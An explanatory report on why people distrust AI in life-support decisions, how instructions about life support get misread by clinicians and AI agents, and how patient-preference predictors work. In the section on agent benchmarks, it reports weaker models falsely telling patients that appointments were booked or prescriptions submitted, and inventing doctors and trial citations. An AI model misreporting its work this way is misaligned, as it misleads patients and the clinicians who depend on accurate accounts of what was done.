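### Competence, accuracy and explanations

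If people object to the robot because they expect it to do its job badly, they should object less when told it does its job well. To test this, Laakasuo and colleagues told 1,089 people either that the doctor worked with great precision and was praised by colleagues, or that the doctor constantly made mistakes. The patient was again in a coma, and everyone rated both the decision to turn off life support and the decision to keep it on.

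When the human and robot were both competent, the gap in approval for turning off life support shrank to 0.15 points, which could be chance. But people approved of the robot 0.47 points less than the human for keeping life support on, where earlier experiments had found little or no gap. Competence raised approval of both, with no reliable sign that it helped robots more. A reputation for competence therefore seems to have shifted the objection to robots from turning life support off to keeping it on, without removing it.

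In a further experiment on accuracy and explanation, all 1,097 participants read about a competent AI doctor that turned off life support. They read that between 77% and 97% of its past predictions had been correct, and that this was much better than a senior human doctor could achieve. Half the participants read that its method was easy to explain, with a short account of how, for example, a decision tree had led to the decision. The others read that its method, such as a deep neural network, was hard to explain.

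Participants noticed the difference in explainability, rating the explainable systems 79 on average and the others 48. But explainability raised approval by only 0.21 points. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised approval by about 0.02 points, and the researchers estimated that an opaque system would need to be about 12 percentage points more accurate to match the approval of an explainable one. Each factor accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval. No participants read about a human doctor, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap in approval between human doctors and AI either factor would close.

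A better explanation might have had a larger effect. Participants learned how a type of algorithm works, whereas a doctor in a family meeting talks about the patient's organ function and prognosis. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues (2022), cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, interviewed 30 physicians and found them unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons behind them.

Explaining the AI can also achieve only so much. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) attributes resistance to medical AI partly to the difficulty of understanding algorithms and partly to people's mistaken belief that they understand how human doctors decide. If so, part of the human doctor's advantage comes from that mistaken belief, which explaining the AI would not correct.

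### Why people may judge the AI more harshly

Bigman and Gray argue that people object to machines making moral decisions because machines seem to lack a complete mind, which has both agency (the ability to think and plan) and experience (the ability to feel). In their story about the injured child, the surgery went ahead in every version. When the child died, people rated HealthComp's right to make the decision at 1.91 out of 5, compared with 2.81 for a human doctor. Both ratings were higher when the surgery succeeded, but HealthComp's (2.71) was still below the doctor's (3.43).

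People also rated HealthComp far below the doctor on both parts of a mind. Once Bigman and Gray accounted for these ratings, they no longer detected a gap in permissibility. But this is a correlation between answers in the same questionnaire, and people who already disliked the computer's role might have rated its mind lower for that reason. In a more direct test, Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. People then thought it was slightly more capable of feeling, but they did not think it was more entitled to decide.

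The coma experiments are harder to reconcile with this theory. A robot lacks a human mind whether it turns the ventilator off or keeps it on, so approval should fall for both decisions. In the English and Czech experiments, it fell only for turning the ventilator off. Bigman and Gray's medical experiments cannot show whether people would have minded HealthComp declining to operate, because it always chose to operate. On the other hand, people objected to a competent robot that kept the patient alive, and they approved less of the robot across most of the conscious patient's treatments. Both findings look more like a general aversion. The theory probably explains part of the distrust. One person interviewed about kidney allocation said that an AI that stopped recognising the value of a person's life "would be the scariest".

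Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) propose a different explanation, uniqueness neglect, which is the worry that an AI will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is particular about them. They found that this resistance to medical AI disappeared when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. But approval still fell in the case of Andy, who is a stranger to every participant. It also fell when a human doctor made the decision on an AI's recommendation.

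Longoni and colleagues studied people's willingness to use medical AI, whereas Laakasuo and colleagues studied their moral approval. People might still worry that a robot would overlook something about Andy. But the story gives him no family, values or earlier statements, so there is almost nothing for the robot to overlook, and the experiments are a poor test of the idea.

Doubts about the robot's competence explain the results better. Laakasuo and colleagues, crediting an anonymous reviewer, suggest that people weigh the two possible mistakes differently. A doctor who keeps life support on for a patient who will never wake can still turn it off later, but turning it off for a patient who might have woken is irreversible. People who are slightly less sure of the robot's prognosis would therefore prefer it to keep life support on. This would explain why the gap at first appeared only for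 decisions to turn life support off, and why it shrank for those decisions when the robot was competent. It does not explain why people then objected to the competent robot keeping life support on, and none of the experiments measured how likely participants thought the patient was to wake.

The effect of an AI's success rate also depends on whether people are choosing between the AI and a doctor. When Bigman and Gray told people that HealthComp and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose it. But when each person read about only one of the two, along with the average success rate for doctors, raising HealthComp's rate to 95% made no measurable difference to whether people thought it should decide. Participants in the coma experiments also judged either a human or an AI doctor in a given role, without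 comparing the two. A family choosing between them and shown both success rates might react differently.

*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) also describes resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others. A strong enough advantage could therefore outweigh it, though nobody has shown how strong it would have to be for life support.

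The University of Turku quotes Laakasuo emphasising patient autonomy. His group's experiment on forced medication supports this, because in it a robot overrode a patient who had refused. The coma story fits less easily because nobody knows what Andy wanted. Turning off his ventilator might violate his wishes or carry them out, and so might keeping it on. The paper is inconsistent on this point. When introducing the experiment on competence, Laakasuo and colleagues write that these decisions involve no clear violation of autonomy, but in their discussion they treat withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient as one.

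The terminally ill patient, by contrast, asked to die in every version, and a gap remained in three of the four. Respecting the patient's wishes was clearly not enough to make the robot as acceptable as a human doctor. He also differs from Andy in age, illness and pain, so even if the gap for removing a respirator disappeared, his request may not be the reason.

Another possibility is that people expect machines to be utilitarian, choosing whatever produces the best overall result even if it harms one person. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested this in four studies with 2,604 people and found that people also distrust advisers who reason this way. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it in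 future. Someone who suspects a robot of trying to free beds or cut costs could object when it turns a ventilator off but not when it keeps one on, which would match the first experiments. But Myers and Everett studied moral advice in general, and nobody asked participants in the coma experiments why they thought the robot acted as it did.

Doubt about the AI's prognosis, combined with the finality of turning off a ventilator, fits the coma results best. But this is a guess made after the results were in, and Laakasuo and colleagues accept that no single factor they studied explains all the findings.

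### How far the results reach

The researchers registered plans for all eight experiments in advance, but describe the work as exploratory. None of their hypotheses held up consistently, and they stopped formally testing theories. They also refined the rules for excluding participants as they went along, though they report essentially the same results with and without the exclusions. The basic finding is that people approve less of an AI turning off a comatose patient's life support than of a human doctor doing so. It is fairly solid, since it appeared in several samples and three languages. Most of the findings about what removes this difference rest on one experiment each.

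In pooled results from seven of the experiments, approval of decisions to end a patient's life or life support was 0.24 standard deviations above average when humans alone made them and 0.08 below average when AI was involved. The difference, about a third of a standard deviation, is fairly small. The pooled results cover lethal drugs as well as withdrawal of life support. They are not a replication, because they come entirely from the researchers' own data.

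The samples were not representative. In the experiments for which the paper gives the figure, between 53% and 80% of participants had a degree, more than in the general population. Participants answered online, mostly in a few minutes, about a fictional patient, and had no personal stake in the decision. Someone whose mother is on a ventilator may care much more about who makes the decision, or may care mainly about whether it is right. The researchers submitted the paper in June 2024, so most of the answers probably predate the AI systems people use now.

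No independent team appears to have repeated the life-support experiments, but later work covers related questions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's chemotherapy recommendation. As the title indicates, accepting the advice could count in the doctor's favour. This need not conflict with the coma experiments, since people may think it reasonable to follow a tool that the hospital provides and still dislike its use to end life support. Other researchers are testing whether the type and timing of AI support change patients' trust in ordinary consultations.

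The vignettes also don't show how opinion might change after a real, widely reported error. In an experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), one AI's immoral act affected people's moral view of AIs in general more than one human's immoral act affected their view of humans. If this carries over to hospitals, a single wrongful withdrawal by an AI could damage trust in other, uninvolved systems.

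The AI did not misunderstand an instruction in any of the eight experiments. Andy had left no instruction, and the terminally ill patient repeated his request until there was no doubt about it. The incompetent robot was described as making mistakes in its work, but not as misreading requests. The lower approval is therefore a reaction to an AI turning off life support when nothing has visibly gone wrong, and it is unknown how much the fear of a misunderstanding would lower approval further. The vignettes also omit the people and documents that would normally establish what a patient wanted. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest adding a DNR statement from the patient and the family's consent to future versions, which would show whether either makes an AI's decision more acceptable.

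## How an instruction about life support can be misunderstood

Before anyone acts on an instruction about life support, someone has to hear or read it, work out what it refers to and notice any conditions. They also have to match it to the right patient, check that it is current and comes from someone entitled to decide, and choose an action that serves its purpose. A mistake at any step can lead staff to stop treatment the patient wanted or continue treatment the patient had refused. Doctors, nurses and ambulance crews already make many of these mistakes. AI agents have made some of the same mistakes in tests on medical records, though better models make several of them much less often.

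### A sentence spoken beside a ventilator

Imagine a woman on a ventilator in a hospital where an AI agent transcribes speech in the room and can enter orders in the medical record. The ventilator's alarm is sounding because mucus has partly blocked her breathing tube. Her daughter says "stop it now", meaning the noise.

An AI agent could mishear what a patient's daughter says. If an alarm drowns out the first two words of "Can't somebody stop it now?", the agent would record her plea as the command "stop it now". If the alarm drowns out the "don't" in "don't stop it", the agent would record the opposite of what she said. A nurse who missed a word would probably ask the daughter to repeat it, but the agent may not detect the gap, because a transcript can look complete with a word missing.

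Even a perfect transcript does not show what the daughter means by "it." She could mean the alarm, the ventilator, a drip, or the suctioning a nurse has just begun. Anyone in the room can see her covering her ears, but an agent with only the transcript has to guess from the earlier conversation. If the family spent the afternoon discussing withdrawal, the agent is more likely to guess the ventilator.

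Medical staff make a similar mistake with DNR orders, which refer only to resuscitation. *TRIAD II* (Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 127 US ambulance workers, and 92% of them understood DNR to mean comfort care or end-of-life care. The paper is part of a series of studies called The Realistic Interpretation of Advance Directives (TRIAD).

In KFF Health News' *That 'Living Will' You Signed?*, Regina Hoffman of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority gives an example of how misreading a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order could harm someone. A patient with a DNR order develops a serious infection after planned surgery. A junior doctor finds the order and assumes the patient has declined all treatment, until a colleague corrects the mistake.

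Doctors also disagree about which treatments a word covers. Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST) is a US form that turns a seriously ill patient's wishes into medical orders. Mirarchi asked 223 emergency doctors about a 70-year-old man whose POLST form refused cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) but accepted defibrillation, an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm. According to KFF Health News, 75% would not have given the shock. The form's wording probably contributed to this, because teams normally use CPR and defibrillation together. The article treats it as the doctors' mistake, because the two are separate interventions.

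### Living wills read without their conditions

A summary can also leave out a condition. Two days before the alarm, the daughter may have told the doctors, "If she's no better by Friday, stop it." If the agent summarised that meeting as "family wants ventilator stopped", her words at the bedside would look like the final go-ahead.

Researchers have studied the misreading of living wills more closely than other misunderstandings, because living wills are conditional. A living will generally takes effect only if the patient can no longer communicate and is terminally ill or permanently unconscious. Until then, it gives staff no reason to withhold treatment. But 90% of the ambulance workers in TRIAD II who read a living will concluded the patient had a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order.

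Doctors did little better in TRIAD III. According to *Clearing up confusion on advance directives* (2012), Mirarchi and his colleagues analysed 768 responses from doctors at training institutions in 34 US states, and 78% misread a living will as a DNR order. The mistake was about as common among family doctors (74%) as among internists (77%) and emergency doctors (80%). Many of the doctors had received training on advance directives, but ACEP Now, a publication for emergency doctors, reports that the training did not help and attributes the problem to a lack of standard terms.

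A later survey asked more than 700 doctors about a case where the misreading would be fatal. A 46-year-old woman, otherwise healthy, has a heart attack and her heart stops. She has a living will refusing all potentially lifesaving treatment. It does not apply because she is not terminally ill, yet KFF Health News reports that only 43% of the doctors would have intervened to save her. Those who would have let her die followed the wording of her refusal but missed the condition it depended on.

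The survey was probably *TRIAD VIII* (2017), which had about 740 respondents. When respondents saw only a living will or POLST form, between 68% and 78% answered "DNR", and they reached a consensus in only two of nine scenarios. Agreement improved when researchers added a video statement by the patient.

Clearer wording also helps, but only partly. In TRIAD II, Mirarchi and colleagues added "full code", the US hospital term meaning that staff should attempt resuscitation, to the living will. In one case, the share of ambulance workers who would insert a breathing tube rose from 15% to 56%. In two others, the share who would defibrillate rose from 40% to 59% and from 36% to 65%. Even with the added words, at least a third in each case did not choose the treatment.

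These surveys may overstate how often the mistake happens in practice, because they all used hypothetical patients and respondents had no colleagues or relatives to consult. The rate also varies with the case. In surveys by QuantiaMD, an online learning network for doctors, 44% of about 10,000 respondents wrongly thought the patient described had a DNR order, 41% correctly said full code and 16% did not know.

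Clinicians have mistaken real patients' living wills for do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders. *A living will misinterpreted as a DNR order* (Katsetos and Mirarchi, 2011) describes one such case. In another, a nurse told Monica Williams-Murphy, a doctor in Alabama, not to resuscitate an unconscious 78-year-old man because he had a living will. The document read "Do everything possible". Williams-Murphy revived him, and he recovered from a urinary tract infection within days.

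Pennsylvania is one of the few places that count these errors. In 2016, its hospitals and other facilities reported nearly 100 events involving patients' resuscitation status. Staff resuscitated 29 patients against their wishes and failed to resuscitate two who had wanted it. The rest were near misses. Hoffman thinks the true number is probably higher.

The reported harm was therefore mostly unwanted treatment, whereas the surveys suggest staff would too often withhold treatment. Perhaps real teams lean towards treating when they are unsure. Deaths caused by a misread living will may also go unreported, because staff appear to have followed the patient's wishes.

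Doctors can also wrongly decide that a condition in an advance directive has not been met. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* (Baumann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies, one of which covered 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital. Only 13% had an advance directive, and the treating doctors judged that half of these directives did not apply to the patient's situation. Researchers who later reviewed the medical records thought that 89% of the patients had met the conditions. However, the researchers knew that the patients had died, which makes a condition such as "no hope of recovery" much easier to judge.

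Written instructions are still useful. *How well do POLST forms assure that patients get the end-of-life care* reports that between 91% and 100% of patients who chose DNR on a POLST form died without anyone attempting CPR. Arthur Derse, a bioethicist at the Medical College of Wisconsin, told KFF Health News that patients are more likely to have their wishes followed with such a document than without one.

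### The wrong patient, an old wish or the wrong speaker

An agent that understood the daughter's words could still apply them to the wrong patient. Its microphone might pick up a voice from the next bed, or the agent might still have a neighbouring patient's record open. The order would look normal to anyone who didn't know what had been said and where. Errors already in the record could make this worse. In one US study in the review by Baumann and colleagues, hospital records wrongly listed 5% of 500 patients as having an advance directive. An agent that relied on such a listing would mistake it for support for limiting treatment.

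The instruction could also be for the right patient but out of date. Perhaps the woman asked last winter never to go on a ventilator, but agreed yesterday, while awake, to spend a few days on one. An agent that finds only the older statement would take the daughter's words as confirming what her mother wanted.

Patients' written wishes often reach hospital staff late or not at all. Of 293 intensive care patients at a German hospital who had an advance directive, only 93 had it in their hospital record. In an older US study of 26 patients with directives, nine directives reached intensive care staff between one and 12 days late, mainly because patients or relatives held them back until the patient was much worse. In a Spanish survey of 331 intensive care doctors and nurses, 91% did not check whether their patients had a directive.

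Staff may fail to follow a patient's newer instruction even when it is in the record. Zarko Sekerez, a leukaemia patient at a Chicago hospital, received one dose of a blood thinner, then told staff he did not want any more. They entered his refusal in his chart but gave him more doses, and he later died at the hospital. The hospital argued that an emergency had overridden the need for consent, and a jury agreed. In 2011 an appeals court overturned the verdict, finding that staff had no reason to treat him against his wishes, and the parties settled the following year.

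In *TRIAD XII*, Mirarchi, Juhasz and colleagues (2019) compared the recorded orders of 101 inpatients with DNR orders at a hospital in Erie with what the patients said they wanted. They interviewed the patient or, in about one case in eight, the person appointed to decide for the patient, mostly within 48 hours of admission. In 44% of cases the stated wishes conflicted with the recorded orders, and in 38% the DNR order was then cancelled.

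A quarter of those who answered had not known that the order existed. Of these 25 people, 22 disagreed with it, compared with 18 of the 64 who had known. More than half of the disagreements therefore came from people who had not known about the order, which suggests that staff had not asked them, or had asked too briefly for them to realise what was being decided. Some patients may instead have changed their minds since the order. Staff could have asked most patients directly, since 84% had capacity.

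The 44% figure must include some conflicts about treatment other than CPR, because only 29 patients said they wanted CPR, the one thing a DNR order rules out. That would fit the wider confusion about what DNR means. In one case, a cardiology team refused to perform a procedure because the patient had a DNR order.

The study also covered only one hospital and only patients who already had a DNR order, so it can't show how many other patients wanted an order and lacked one. Interviewers may have influenced some answers. The cancelled orders are stronger evidence than the interviews alone because they changed what staff would do if the patient's heart stopped.

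Clinicians issued these orders, often without authority from the patient. In the invented case, the daughter may be devoted to her mother but have no right to decide for her, because the mother appointed her son. A transcript of the daughter's words does not show this, and might not even distinguish her from a visitor or a doctor treating someone else.

Sometimes the right person gives an instruction about life support, but not in a form that staff can accept. According to MSD Manuals' *Do-Not-Resuscitate (DNR) Orders and Portable Medical Orders*, US first responders almost always have to start life support unless someone shows them a valid DNR order or a portable medical order such as a POLST form; a living will is not enough. *Do not resuscitate (DNR) emergency medical services (EMS) protocol variation* (2025) reviewed ambulance rules from US states and the 50 most populous cities and found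 that they differ on whether crews may accept documents, bracelets or a spoken refusal. The same refusal could therefore stop a resuscitation in one city but not in another.

### Doing what was asked instead of what was meant

Suppose the agent gets all of this right and understands that the daughter wants the noise to stop. It could raise the pressure at which the alarm sounds. The room would go quiet, but the mucus would still be in the tube, and the next blockage might not set off the alarm. Turning off the ventilator and its alarm would also end the noise. A nurse would silence the alarm for a minute or two and clear the tube, because the daughter also wants her mother to be comfortable and safe.

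Doctors who look past the words of an instruction to its purpose can end up overriding the patient. Among 879 US intensive care doctors surveyed in 1995, 34% said they would continue ventilation against a patient's wishes. Their reasons included a belief that the patient might recover, concern for the patient's best interests and fear of being sued. An AI agent that guessed at purposes could make the same mistake, and it would be hard to tell from its record whether it had understood the patient or replaced the patient's judgement with its own.

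Small risks at each step also add up. If an agent got the hearing, reference, conditions, identity, date, authority and purpose each right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 7% of instructions would still go wrong somewhere. Real errors are not independent, and colleagues catch many of them. The figure only illustrates why an agent can be reliable at every step and still not reliable enough for an irreversible decision.

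### Tests of AI agents in medical records

Researchers have tested AI agents on prescriptions, referrals, appointments and searches of medical records, but none of the tests described here involved withdrawing life support. The agents also received typed text and were told which patient it concerned, so the tests did not measure how often an agent would mishear someone or open the wrong record.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agents worked in a copy of a medical record system, using disguised records of Stanford patients. They had to find the relevant data, reach a decision, enter any orders and write a note, which took an average of 27 calls to software tools. GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models tested, completing 46.3% of tasks, but it succeeded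 in all three attempts on only 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open-source model, completed 18.7%, and Grok-4.20 completed 5.3%.

A typical task had six or seven checkpoints, and an agent that missed one failed the task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In most office work that would be a minor flaw, but a detail missing from an instruction about life support could be the condition that determines whether treatment should continue.

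On average, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 18.8% carrying out an action, 18.4% documentation and 12.4% finding data. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct action in the note without creating the order. In intensive care, this could leave a note recording that the patient now wants resuscitation while the old DNR order remains active, and a doctor who read only the note would have no reason to suspect a problem.

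Better models do seem to forget fewer orders. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.6 in every category, including this one. But forgotten orders made up a similar share of every model's errors, so they have not fallen any faster than other errors. Liu and colleagues conclude from the similar share that these failures are largely independent of how capable the model is. That doesn't quite follow, because the number of failures can fall while their share stays the same.

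*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that deal with patients directly. The researchers, who work for Amazon, had ten models each hold 1,200 conversations with simulated primary care patients. The agents could book appointments, request prescriptions, message doctors and update patients' details. Two AI models scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six measures, with 3 counting as a pass. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, at 4.25, and Qwen3-Next-80B the lowest, at 3.10.

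The table gives pass rates for five of the models on the three measures most relevant here. Workflow accuracy covers whether the agent confirmed and carried out actions correctly. Triage covers whether it asked enough questions and judged how urgently the patient needed care.

| Model | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
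| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 58% | 32% |

The two models that scored the conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second. They may have given higher scores to answers that resembled their own, although they were not told which model had produced each conversation. As a check, clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. Depending on the measure, 79% to 93% of their scores were within one point of the AI scores. The AI scores for safety were on average nearly a point lower than the clinicians' scores.

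In the most alarming failures, models made things up. Qwen3-Next-80B frequently told patients, falsely, that it had booked an appointment or submitted a prescription. Some weak models also invented details of doctors and pharmacies, and even citations to clinical trials. The strongest models never claimed to have completed a task they hadn't attempted. Among the weaker models, GPT-OSS-120B rarely made such claims and offered patients workarounds instead.

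The strongest models made subtler mistakes, sometimes acting without asking the patient to confirm or failing to check what the software had done. Some Claude models repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when they had booked it for 3 July. All kinds of agents tended to process a routine request without asking about the patient's health, even when the record gave reasons for concern. They did worse at triage with patients who were terse, stoic or sceptical, and the effect was largest for GPT-5.5. Someone who says only "stop it now" beside an alarm would give an agent even less information.

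*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the records of a working hospital in Tokyo and asked it to find information about eight patients with a serious blood infection. The model always chose the right tool and made almost no mistakes on simple requests. Most errors came from searching the wrong range of dates or misreading a long list of results. For one patient, it gave the wrong latest white blood cell count in five of ten attempts. When data on antibiotics were unavailable, it named two drugs that the researchers' instructions had included only to show the format of an answer.

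That last error could also happen in end-of-life care. An agent that found no record of a patient's wishes might instead use whatever was in its instructions, such as a sample order for comfort care. The study was small and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the example is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it would happen today.

An agent can also change a record without checking whether the change is right. In an example from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to change a patient's COVID-19 status to positive, citing confirmed laboratory results. The agent makes the change immediately. The software confirms the change but warns that the result is unverified and conflicts with a negative test on file. Because the warnings arrive with the confirmation, the agent could have avoided the error only by checking the record first. The software also accepted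 an unverified change, so making the agent more careful would solve only part of the problem.

The example is synthetic, like all 1,000 records of agents' actions in ATBench. Li and colleagues built the records to test whether other AI models can recognise unsafe behaviour, and deliberately made roughly half of them unsafe. The records therefore cannot show how often real agents make such changes.

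### Which errors a better model would prevent

Better models clearly make things up less often. They also miss fewer details, leave fewer orders unentered and notice more risks in a patient's record. GPT-5.5, for example, declined to provide a heart drug that could have been dangerous for a patient with asthma. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

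AI agents fail to ask enough questions partly because of the model's capability and partly because of the agent's design. The best models passed the triage measure more than twice as often as the worst, but Vatanparvar and colleagues found that the same model might question one patient thoroughly and act too soon with the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on safety and workflow but passed triage in only 36% of conversations, compared with 60% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions to include clinical screening and safety principles, pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every measure without any change to the model. They had written the new instructions in response to failures on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

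Some errors happen because the agent lacks information. If the transcript leaves out the daughter covering her ears, a better model may make a more sensible guess about what "it" means, but it can only guess. If nobody has recorded that the patient appointed her son, no model can learn this by reasoning about the record. A better model can at most notice the gap, decline to act and ask someone who knows.

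Even that will not help if the record looks complete but is wrong. An agent that read every chart in TRIAD XII correctly would have found a DNR order for all 101 patients, including the 29 who wanted CPR.

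## Verifying what the patient wants

A medical record can look complete and still be wrong about the patient, so someone has to check an instruction about life support against other evidence before acting on it. Verified intent is evidence from this check that staff have understood the instruction correctly and that it comes from someone entitled to give it. When patients cannot answer for themselves, staff rely on documents and relatives, and some researchers would add an AI model's prediction of what the patient would want.

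### What staff need to establish

ALiEM, a website for emergency doctors, describes an invented case in which the patient's wishes are unclear. A 79-year-old man with heart disease and advanced Parkinson's disease arrives at hospital with chest pain. His record contains an unsigned living will, several years old, with only the words "no CPR/allow natural death" circled. His children argue about what he would want and say the document must belong to someone else. His heart stops while the daughter who holds his power of attorney is out of town and not answering her phone.

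The doctor needs to know whether the document is the patient's, which is harder to establish without a signature. If it is, the doctor also needs to know whether he had capacity when he circled the words. Parkinson's disease can affect thinking, so a witness or a doctor's note from the time would help. The refusal may depend on a condition, such as terminal illness, that he does not meet. He may also have changed his mind since. His wife and children may know him well, but he gave the authority to decide to the daughter who is away.

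An emergency team has seconds to settle all this, and starting resuscitation at least keeps the other options open. Withdrawing a ventilator is rarely so urgent. Staff usually have hours or days to reach the daughter, so they have much less excuse for acting on an unchecked instruction.

In a second version of the case, the record also includes a video that the man made a year earlier in his doctor's office. In it, he asks for comfort care only and refuses resuscitation and a breathing tube. The video shows whose wishes these are and roughly how recent they are, but it does not prove that he had capacity or that he felt the same a year later.

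### From the patient's own words to a relative's guess

The strongest evidence of what a patient wants is what they say now, if they have capacity. When that is impossible, Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, rank wishes the patient expressed earlier above those that others infer from the patient's values and past choices. Staff do not always use the strongest evidence. In Erie, most of the patients whose DNR orders contradicted their wishes could have been asked. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

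A recorded statement comes next, because it lets the patient explain a choice as well as state it. *TRIAD VIII* tested whether this helps doctors by randomly sending 1,366 of them one of two surveys, and 54% replied. Both surveys presented nine cases involving a living will or a POLST form, but one also included a scripted video of the patient talking about their choices. *TRIAD VIII* found that the video changed doctors' answers about resuscitation status in seven of the nine cases, by 9% to 62%. The number of cases in which doctors reached a consensus rose from two to four.

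Wolters Kluwer's *Video messages clarify patients' wishes for critical versus end-of-life care* (2017) adds that the study defined consensus as 95% agreement, and that in five of the seven cases the video made doctors more likely to choose full treatment. Doctors who had only the written document were therefore more willing to limit treatment. Even with a video written to be clear, doctors failed to reach consensus in five of nine cases, and real patients may ramble or contradict themselves. A lack of training could explain some of the disagreement, since ALiEM reports that only 41% of the doctors had ever been taught to interpret these documents, typically for less than two hours.

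A POLST form is usually better evidence than a living will because the patient completes it with a clinician, who can explain the options and correct misunderstandings. A doctor's signature makes it an order that staff have to follow. *Advance Care Planning* points out that people can write a living will without consulting a doctor, and that some leave it in a safe deposit box or a glovebox. POLST forms are for seriously ill people whom doctors expect to die within about a year, so most healthy adults could have only a living will. But a living will from last month may be better evidence than a POLST form signed before the patient unexpectedly recovered.

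Without a usable statement from the patient, staff turn to a surrogate, but surrogates often misjudge what the patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies of 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference.

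Some smaller studies contradict the finding about discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and another of 60 pairs in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values with a researcher. The kind of conversation may matter. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which talking about end-of-life wishes made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know, but did not make them more accurate, so a confident surrogate may still be wrong.

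Pope explains in *Video Advance Directives* that the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Cruzan* allows US states to require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes, not just a surrogate's word, before a family can have life support withdrawn.

### How preference predictors work

Preference predictors are meant to outperform surrogates, or at least help them. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a simple one. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise do not. The researchers applied this rule to every patient, regardless of age, religion or any other personal characteristic.

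The rule used no information about the individual patient, but it predicted patients' choices about as accurately as their surrogates, relatives who had known them for years (78.5% versus 78.4% in the same scenarios). Both figures are above 68% because these scenarios were easier, and many described familiar situations such as a coma. The researchers also had to decide which vaguely worded scenarios counted as hopeless, which could have helped the rule.

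*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) examined whether a fuller population model was feasible. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health and values, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the model would estimate how likely such a person was to want the treatment.

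According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler saw three ways to use the estimate. It could inform a discussion, act as a default that the surrogate could reject, or act as a stronger default that doctors would follow unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. In the last case, the model would come close to making the decision.

*Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) found the kind of pattern such a model needs. Among 1,430 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over, 58.6% said they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. With other characteristics held constant, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to want it, and people aged 75 or over were 20 points less likely than those under 65. Italian speakers were 25 points more likely to want it than German speakers.

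The Munich model uses machine learning, in which software finds such patterns itself. Its data came from 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three versions. One used only demographic facts, another used information that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added more about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The highest accuracy in predicting whether someone would want resuscitation was 70.6%. All three versions did better than the participants' own partners.

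*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor, called P4, that would learn from the patient's own words. With the patient's permission, developers would collect material such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers, and use it to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further so that its output reflects that material. If the patient later lost capacity, doctors and family could ask the model which treatment the patient would probably want, and weigh its answer with everything else they knew.

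Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues said in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. A system called P4-DT has since reached 81.7% accuracy in a test with 12 patient-surrogate pairs. That is promising, but in such a small test each patient could account for about eight percentage points of the result.

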